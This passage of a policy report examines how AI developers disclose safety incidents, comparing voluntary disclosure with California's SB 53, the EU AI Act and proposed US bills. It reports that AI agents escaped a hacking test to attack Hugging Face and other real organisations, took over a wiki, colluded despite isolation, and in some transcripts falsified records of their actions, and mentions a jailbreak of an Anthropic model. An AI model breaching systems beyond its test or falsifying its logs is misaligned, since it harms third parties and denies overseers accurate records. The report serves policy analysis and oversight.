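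Still, OpenAI volunteered the information. It found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack in July. No one in Australia had noticed anything, so the public might never have learned of the breach if the company had kept quiet. OpenAI was candid in the sense that it raised the matter first, but its disclosure was late and partly wrong.

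The government was also slow. Its AI Safety Institute, the body most like AISI, heard about the breach from other officials nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia waited 12 days before asking OpenAI any questions, although the company had offered to brief the agency's security staff. A voluntary system needs someone in government who is expecting reports. OpenAI might have moved faster if it had known whom to call, but it could hardly have thought a public inbox was the best way to reach a national government.

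In New York on September 23, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach and complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese then said the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). By then the breach had been widely reported, and OpenAI had little left to gain by holding back.

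OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." It would now notify affected parties immediately, and it was extending its review of test runs back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A company that is apologizing is poorly placed to oppose such a rule, but Kwon evidently did not argue that a legal duty would make OpenAI less open. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry his company would have notified the government within days. That claim is untested because Anthropic had found no breach of Australian government sites.

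### Gemini and the German wiki

Google said nothing publicly about a similar event until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. In May 2026 an outside firm, Irregular, was testing the hacking abilities of Google's Gemini model when the model got into the websites of three real companies. The public found out in September. Fischer and Presta put Google's delay at nearly two months. The gap between the test and the disclosure was much longer, so they may be counting from when Google learned what had happened.

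Google said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the exercise and stopped when it detected the error. The company called this "mistaken identity" and had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had "acted appropriately," according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, adds that the testing firm had set up the test incorrectly.

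If that account is right, the incident reveals little about Gemini's character, but a government tester would still want to know about it. It was at least a near miss, and the same testing firm was involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI. An official who had heard about the first incident could have warned the other companies, much as one airline's warning might have saved TWA flight 514. Google's public silence doesn't show whether it told CAISI or AISI privately.

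OpenAI did not initially disclose another incident, in which a large group of its agents took over a disused German-language wiki earlier in 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* on September 7. Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already made public, and so had not followed the security-incident procedure it used for Hugging Face.

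Google's explanation for not disclosing its incident was that it wasn't misalignment, while OpenAI gave the opposite reason for not disclosing its own. Both explanations may be sincere. But a company that decides how to classify an event also decides whether anyone hears about it, and it can do so without lying or even feeling that it has hidden something. Opponents of mandates worry that lawyers will leave out whatever falls outside a legal definition. Here the companies used their own definitions, and the incidents still went undisclosed.

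### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed far more about the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. The attack took place around July 11 and 12, 2026, while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and it became public within two weeks. Hugging Face is large and technically expert, and could have disclosed the attack first. The disclosure model predicts that developers disclose faster when discovery is likely. OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face, Medicare and wiki cases fits that prediction, though three cases from one company can't establish it.

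It was less clear whom OpenAI had told in government. In July, The National (2026) asked whether the company had notified federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and neither the White House's cyber office nor OpenAI answered before publication. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. California later sued the company.

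OpenAI discussed the attack at a security conference in August and published a technical report late that month. It also let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

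OpenAI first planned to give the researchers two days. It invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and then a third time with a fuller set of records. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

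But OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. The researchers could examine events between June 26 and July 13, but not earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, or how the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

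The investigators published new estimates that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although the test was meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Automatic records may therefore be a less dependable substitute for a developer's candor than flight recorders are for a pilot's, because the agents can falsify some of what is recorded.

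METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so its work is not an audit of the company's disclosures. METR acknowledges in a proposal described by The Decoder that a full investigation would also look for the causes in the model's training and could take weeks or months.

METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they write in a footnote to their report that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and praise OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" in answering questions.

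Opponents of mandates can fairly cite this as expert support, since people who investigate AI companies for a living think disclosure is fragile enough to need protecting. But the footnote also shows a drawback of that protection. METR had to consider how OpenAI would react because OpenAI could refuse the next visit. New York's bank examiners softened their findings to keep the banks' goodwill even though no bank could make them leave. Still, an investigator with a legal right to enter would probably be received less warmly and would have less reason to choose its words carefully.

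### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had even greater access to Anthropic to study how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, a subject that could matter more than any single incident. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a risk report Anthropic had published in February did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic nonetheless let METR's staff work inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

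In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or three times would not have surprised METR. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

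That is a reasonable purpose, and possibly one that serves the public if faster progress is dangerous. It also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell from outside how much of the deleted material would have helped a rival. They do know that something is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended on what it removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Government testers could ask for the same terms, which are a small burden on a developer and stop it from presenting an edited report as complete.

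METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

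The public sentence was defensible but more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic was more candid with METR, a reviewer it had invited, than with everyone else, as the candor claim would predict when a reviewer can't punish anyone. METR then used what it had read to correct the public impression. Anthropic's published report would have slightly misled a government tester that relied on it. But METR is not a government body, and its reviews don't show what Anthropic told CAISI about the same subject. The reason for the redactions wouldn't apply to a tester that could keep the information from rivals.

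### The disclosures nobody sees

Outsiders know only about the disclosures that became public. These overrepresent failures, because a developer and a tester who quietly fix a problem have little reason to announce it. The informal warnings that defenders of voluntary testing value are therefore the most likely to be missing from the public record. The record also omits every problem that a company successfully hid.

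An outsider can't calculate how far the two gaps cancel out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that developers have made 100 serious findings, and compare an industry that volunteers most of them with one that volunteers few.

| | Candid industry | Secretive industry |
|---|---|---|
| Findings told to testers privately | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, how many later become public | 2 | 2 |
| Findings kept from testers | 20 | 80 |
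| Of these, how many later come out | 5 | 5 |

In both industries, the public hears of seven cases, and in five of them the developer had kept quiet. Outsiders would need to know how often testers publicize what they hear and how often secrets leak to tell the industries apart, and they know neither number. But *v* is 80% in one industry and 20% in the other, a difference large enough to reverse the case for a reporting duty in the arithmetic at the start of this report.

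Companies also control part of what becomes public after a test. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one company's filing, which cites OpenAI's o1, describes work with the American and British institutes and with private testers. The company promises to report some of their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant," and it decides what is relevant.

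The sample can mislead about individual companies too. OpenAI appears in most of the embarrassing cases, but it also searched what it described as billions of old runs for incidents and told Australia what it had found. A developer that never searched would have a cleaner record but might have had just as many breaches. Anthropic has published a report on its own incidents. The absence of bad news about other developers could mean that their agents behaved well, that the companies told officials privately, or that the companies haven't looked.

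## What AI developers have disclosed under legal duties and government orders

A legal duty to report should bring in findings that developers would otherwise keep to themselves if compulsion works, and make developers more guarded if it backfires. Frontier developers have faced three such duties so far, under an American order that lasted about a year, a Californian law and the EU's AI Act. None of them clearly covered the events that worried officials most in 2026, so the public knows of few disclosures made under them.

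### The Defense Production Act order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to share information with the Commerce Department, including their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The administration began to apply the rule in January 2024. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quotes the White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public." The companies had agreed on broad categories of tests, but there was no common standard for running them yet, so a developer could comply fully by submitting reassuring results from weak tests.

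President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The companies' filings never became public, so outsiders can't judge whether the government learned anything from them.

The order offers a rough test of whether a reporting duty makes developers less willing to cooperate voluntarily. In August 2024, while it was in force, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, even though the institute belonged to the department that received the compulsory reports. The institute's access kept growing after the duty ended. Developers evidently did not see a reporting duty as a reason to refuse access, but granting access does not show that they were candid with testers. The duty was also mild. It applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold few if any released models had reached by then, and it gave officials no power to delay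 a release.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and has extra rules for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

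The report can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New Zealand's airlines, by contrast, must investigate a serious incident and report its causes. Large AI developers must also send summaries to the state of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

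Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. But officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, and SB 53 does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. SB 53 therefore protects developers mainly from publicity, whereas Denmark's aviation law protected people who filed reports from punishment as well.

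The law also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation. This should make concealment riskier, although the protection covers only staff whose job is to handle critical safety incidents.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes also weakened the duty to report hacking incidents.

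In the disclosure model, such a penalty alone gives a developer little reason to disclose a problem. Suppose that disclosure would cost the developer $100 million in delays and lost sales and bring it no benefit. The developer discloses only if *p*(*L* + *F*) is at least *L*, so the chance of discovery must be at least *L*/(*L* + *F*). That is 99% with a penalty of $1 million, and would have been 91% with the original $10 million. A company may still comply because it wants to obey the law or fears the embarrassment of breaking it.

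### Why the break-ins fell outside the definition

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and the attack on Hugging Face fits none of them clearly.

| What the law counts | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No known injuries or deaths |
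| A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, causes harm | No known harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

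Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers on August 10, 2026, that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. One reason, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion is narrower than that, because it applies only to the deception clause, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to bring out deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR reported on August 26, 16 days after Snow spoke, that the agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The developer has to be the first to judge whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

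Few people seem to have argued for this interpretation. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by AI agents has clearly met the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but the earlier bill would have required annual outside audits of developers' safety practices, which SB 53 does not.

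Other American laws fill little of the gap. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. But Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior it finds during testing if the behavior causes neither such an incident nor such a leak.

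### How many reports California has received

California has published no count of the incident reports it has received. Developers and the public can file confidentially through the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which gives no figures. The first annual summary, due from January 1, 2027, will combine the incidents that officials have reviewed and omit the companies' names. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

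Even a count of zero would be weak evidence about whether companies complied, because the definition is so narrow that honest companies might have had nothing to report. In this report's opening formula, the share *d* of serious findings that the duty covers is close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on *w*, the share that developers continue to volunteer.

Companies did disclose some incidents that SB 53 did not require them to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publicized cases in which their agents had got into other organizations' systems. According to KQED, OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face. The law did not stop companies from disclosing more than it required, but there are no figures from before 2026 to show whether they would have disclosed more without it.

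OpenAI had little chance of hiding the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

By late August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, concludes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

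### Penalties for breaking one's own promises

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

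These allegations show an advantage of compulsory publication, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it released, which they could not do with a private warning to CAISI. But a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition could explain these changes as well as SB 53 could.

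SB 53 has more careful rules on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security information from its published documents, but it must keep the unredacted versions for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. METR had to negotiate for a similar right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions.

### The duty to report in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay." The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

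The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. In the earlier example, where disclosure costs $100 million, a fine that large would make disclosure worthwhile once the chance of discovery reached about 11%. The maximum European fine could therefore influence a developer in cases where California's could not, if the developer expected to pay close to the maximum.

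It is much less clear what the developer has to report. The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Commission guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding.

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the AI Act's reporting duty covered the Hugging Face attack. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that similar incidents in the future may escape the duty. The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack,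 because OpenAI had already released it to a small group of partners.

According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the European code of practice for AI companies, which OpenAI signed in 2025, says that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing." This wording is meant to make reporting less frightening. The code also calls for developers to consider near misses when they reassess their own safety measures. The AI Act never mentions near misses, so a developer may have to consider one in its reassessment without having to report it to the AI Office.

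### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that both companies had privately told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. The official probably meant before the companies' own announcements, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Even so, both companies reported their incidents before August 2, when the office's enforcement powers began, including the power to fine them.

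OpenAI filed no formal report about two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One was its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Hennis writes that OpenAI did report the takeover, but Euractiv had asked the Commission. The other involved RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent security researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

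European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. The AI Office had asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), it asked because it had found the documents they had already shared insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that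 lawyers still disputed whether the AI Act applied.

### Minimal compliance or an unclear rule

The AI Office may have been dissatisfied because OpenAI gave it as little as possible, or because OpenAI reported early, before finishing its own investigation, and planned to add details later. Neither side has published the report, so outsiders can't tell which. Bot Mutiny also describes the insufficient documents as voluntary disclosures, which makes it harder to say that they fell short of a legal duty.

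OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident even though it could have argued that the law's wording didn't require it to, so it did more than the minimum in that case. Its silence about the wiki and RubyGems incidents is more consistent with a narrow reading of the duty, which Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be applying. But those incidents also seem to have done less harm, and reasonable lawyers could conclude that neither was serious enough to require a report.

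The likelihood of discovery explains all three decisions at least as well as the wording of the law does. OpenAI reported the attack that its victim had already noticed, but not the two incidents that others later uncovered. It behaved much the same way without a legal duty, although it eventually told Australia about a breach that nobody there had noticed. The AI Act's reporting duty therefore seems to have changed little by the summer of 2026, when the possibility of fines was still new. OpenAI probably also took advantage of how unclear the rule was.

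The AI Office can also demand information, a power that may prove more important than the duty to report. A developer that gives an incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers aren't enough, the office can examine the model itself and ask for its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A developer asked a direct question can't stay silent on the grounds that an event doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. But officials have to know what to ask, and in the RubyGems case they learned that from outside researchers.

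The Commission has also given developers some reason to talk to it informally. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it had not sent formal requests to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's step-by-step approach and suggests that informal talks can continue alongside legal powers. However, OpenAI and Anthropic received formal questions even though they had told the Commission about their incidents early.

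### The order against Anthropic's models

Developers also have to consider what governments may do once they know about a problem. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations. Three days later the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending both models for everyone.

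The government acted after it reportedly heard that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The jailbreak could get the model to help with hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards were imperfect but said they worked better than those on any earlier model, and that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety points out, however, that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 would pose much the same danger.

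On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a few trusted American companies and agencies. On June 30 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the order. Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, was available worldwide again the next day, after being unavailable for less than three weeks.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the government mainly for being unpredictable. It also warns that restricting foreigners' access affects safety institutes outside the United States and weakens cooperation among allies. An order meant to protect security can therefore hinder government testers such as AISI.

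Outside researchers reportedly found the jailbreak, so the government was not punishing Anthropic for disclosing it. But Anthropic had warned officials and the public for months about its models' hacking abilities, and some of its defenders thought these warnings had made it a target. If they were right, other developers would have learned to be quieter about their models' dangers.

The government's treatment of OpenAI makes that lesson less certain. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Officials seem to have been worried about hacking abilities, whichever company's models had them. A developer that said less might still have faced restrictions, since the NSA can test for these abilities itself.

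### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta had earlier announced an investigation. State officials had said in August that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to them, but the state could still sue over the attack itself.

Mission Local notes that many of the public details came from OpenAI and the outside investigators it had invited in. Another developer could reasonably worry that a candid account of an accident will help someone sue it. Its lawyers would probably advise it to publish less, or to limit what investigators may examine, as OpenAI had done with METR. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that the resulting report contained little about OpenAI's organizational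 failures.

But the lawsuit concerns harm to another company, Hugging Face, which had caught the attack and gone to the police before OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had stayed silent and investigators had later traced the attack to it, the company would have faced questions about concealment too. A rule that shielded developers from all consequences of an accident once they disclosed it would leave victims like Hugging Face worse off. A rule that only barred using the disclosure as evidence, as with pilots' reports to NASA, would harm them less.

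### Whether developers have become quieter

The prediction that such actions will silence developers is based mostly on developers' incentives, and the public record since June gives it little support. In July, Anthropic told the Commission and the public that its models had broken into three organizations. In August, it let METR's staff begin work inside the company. The same month, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. OpenAI disclosed this only two months after the government had restricted a competitor's models because of their hacking abilities.

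Both companies also told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography, though possibly before California sued OpenAI.

OpenAI's silence about the wiki and RubyGems continued well after the export-control order, as did its alleged failure to publish its risk assessments. Fear of the government could have contributed to these decisions, but embarrassment or a narrow reading of the law would also explain them. OpenAI had also refused to be fully open with members of Congress, who asked for key records about the Hugging Face attack and had received little by September, Mission Local reports.

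The comparison between companies is more worrying for candor. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted to losing containment of their models, according to KQED. The AI Office then investigated only those two over such incidents. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked. The Hugging Face attack was serious, and a concealed incident can look much worse when it comes out, but a developer that overlooks this might conclude from the summer's events that staying silent is safer.

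Developers could also have stopped telling CAISI about odd results that have hurt nobody, which their public announcements wouldn't show.

### Fear of consequences without a mandate

Neither the United States nor California had a testing mandate when it acted against an AI developer. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under its general power over exports, and California sued OpenAI, which a state attorney general can do without having tested a company's models. Developers that work with a tester voluntarily therefore still have to worry about what the rest of the government might do with the information.

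In the disclosure model, this alone can silence a developer, even if no new law is passed. In the earlier example, a developer on voluntary terms told officials about a minor finding because disclosure was worth 20 to it, slightly more than the 18 it could expect to save by concealing the finding. Now suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that officials who learn of the finding will overreact and impose a restriction that causes it a loss of 100. Its expected loss *L* rises from 20 to 30, and the expected saving from silence rises to 27. Because that is more than the benefit of 20, the developer stops telling them.

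Opponents of mandates are right that fear of punishment can make developers less candid, but wrong that only a mandate would introduce this fear. A mandate would add to it if officials could block releases at will, but might reduce it if the law specified which findings could justify a restriction and barred other agencies from using what developers told the tester. In the example, the developer would resume reporting the minor finding to officials if a law cut the chance of an overreaction from one in ten to one in fifty.

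## How proposed testing laws would treat what developers disclose

Whether a law makes developers more afraid to talk depends largely on who receives their reports and what the recipients may do with them. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the bills differ.

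| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a release requires | No approval and no binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act is strictly a testing mandate, because the other two bills leave testing to private organizations. The act would also require incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

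Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give developers the strongest reason to be guarded with government testers, because officials who hear a worrying remark could refuse to approve the model. But Hashim and colleagues think the bill would effectively formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, developers already have this reason to be guarded, and the bill would strengthen it less than it seems.

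The SAFE AI Act would change what developers risk by talking to CAISI, which has no powers of its own today. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies limit how quickly their models' abilities grow and keep people meaningfully in charge. A company that told CAISI how much AI was speeding up its research would be telling the agency that could order it to slow down. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a developer that reported an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be admitting to something it might have to pay for.

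### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without him. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) shows in detail how a federal reporting duty might work. Much of it resembles California's SB 53, but it differs in several of the parts that matter most for candor.

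| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| When loss of control counts | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on | An under secretary of commerce, and any state attorney general who opts in |
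| Highest fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million a day |
| Express exemption from public records law | Yes | Not for incident reports |
| Ban on using the report against the developer | No | No |

The first change would probably bring the Hugging Face attack within the law. A federal draft from June also covered loss of control without injury but left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version covers both but doesn't define loss of control, so Google could still argue that it never lost control of Gemini, because the model stopped when it detected its mistake.

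The new deadline would make it harder to delay a report until an investigation is over, as Novartis and OpenAI both did. A developer could report what it knew within 72 hours and amend the report later. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, so it would have had to report it by about August 15 instead of September 10. But it would have reported to the US Commerce Department, and the July bill doesn't require developers to tell the victim, so Australia might not have found out any sooner.

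A company's lawyers would worry more about who else could read the report. The under secretary must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but state attorneys general can opt in to receive the same reports and can sue developers that break the reporting rules. The bill doesn't stop the attorneys general from using a report in other cases. California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over Hugging Face, could opt in to receive every developer's incident reports. Developers would also lack the protection that banks have for legal advice shared with a regulator.

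The July bill does more to protect developers from sudden restrictions. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only because of an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a danger that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other federal official, including the president, could use other means to restrict a model because of such a risk. A strange result in a half-trained model would be unlikely to meet this standard, so developers would have less reason to hide it.

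Officials could still restrict a model on some lesser ground, and the export-control order against Anthropic might have been such a case. The secretary could also issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's public model was unavailable. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but courts generally couldn't review the order during that time.

### New state laws and a British proposal

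New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are due to take effect at the start of 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. But as in California, an event in New York generally counts as an incident only if it causes actual harm, so an escape that hurt nobody could go unreported in either state.

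The June federal draft would have replaced the main state laws with federal rules, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to report the same incident to California, New York and the Commerce Department. Each extra recipient makes a leak or a lawsuit a little more likely.

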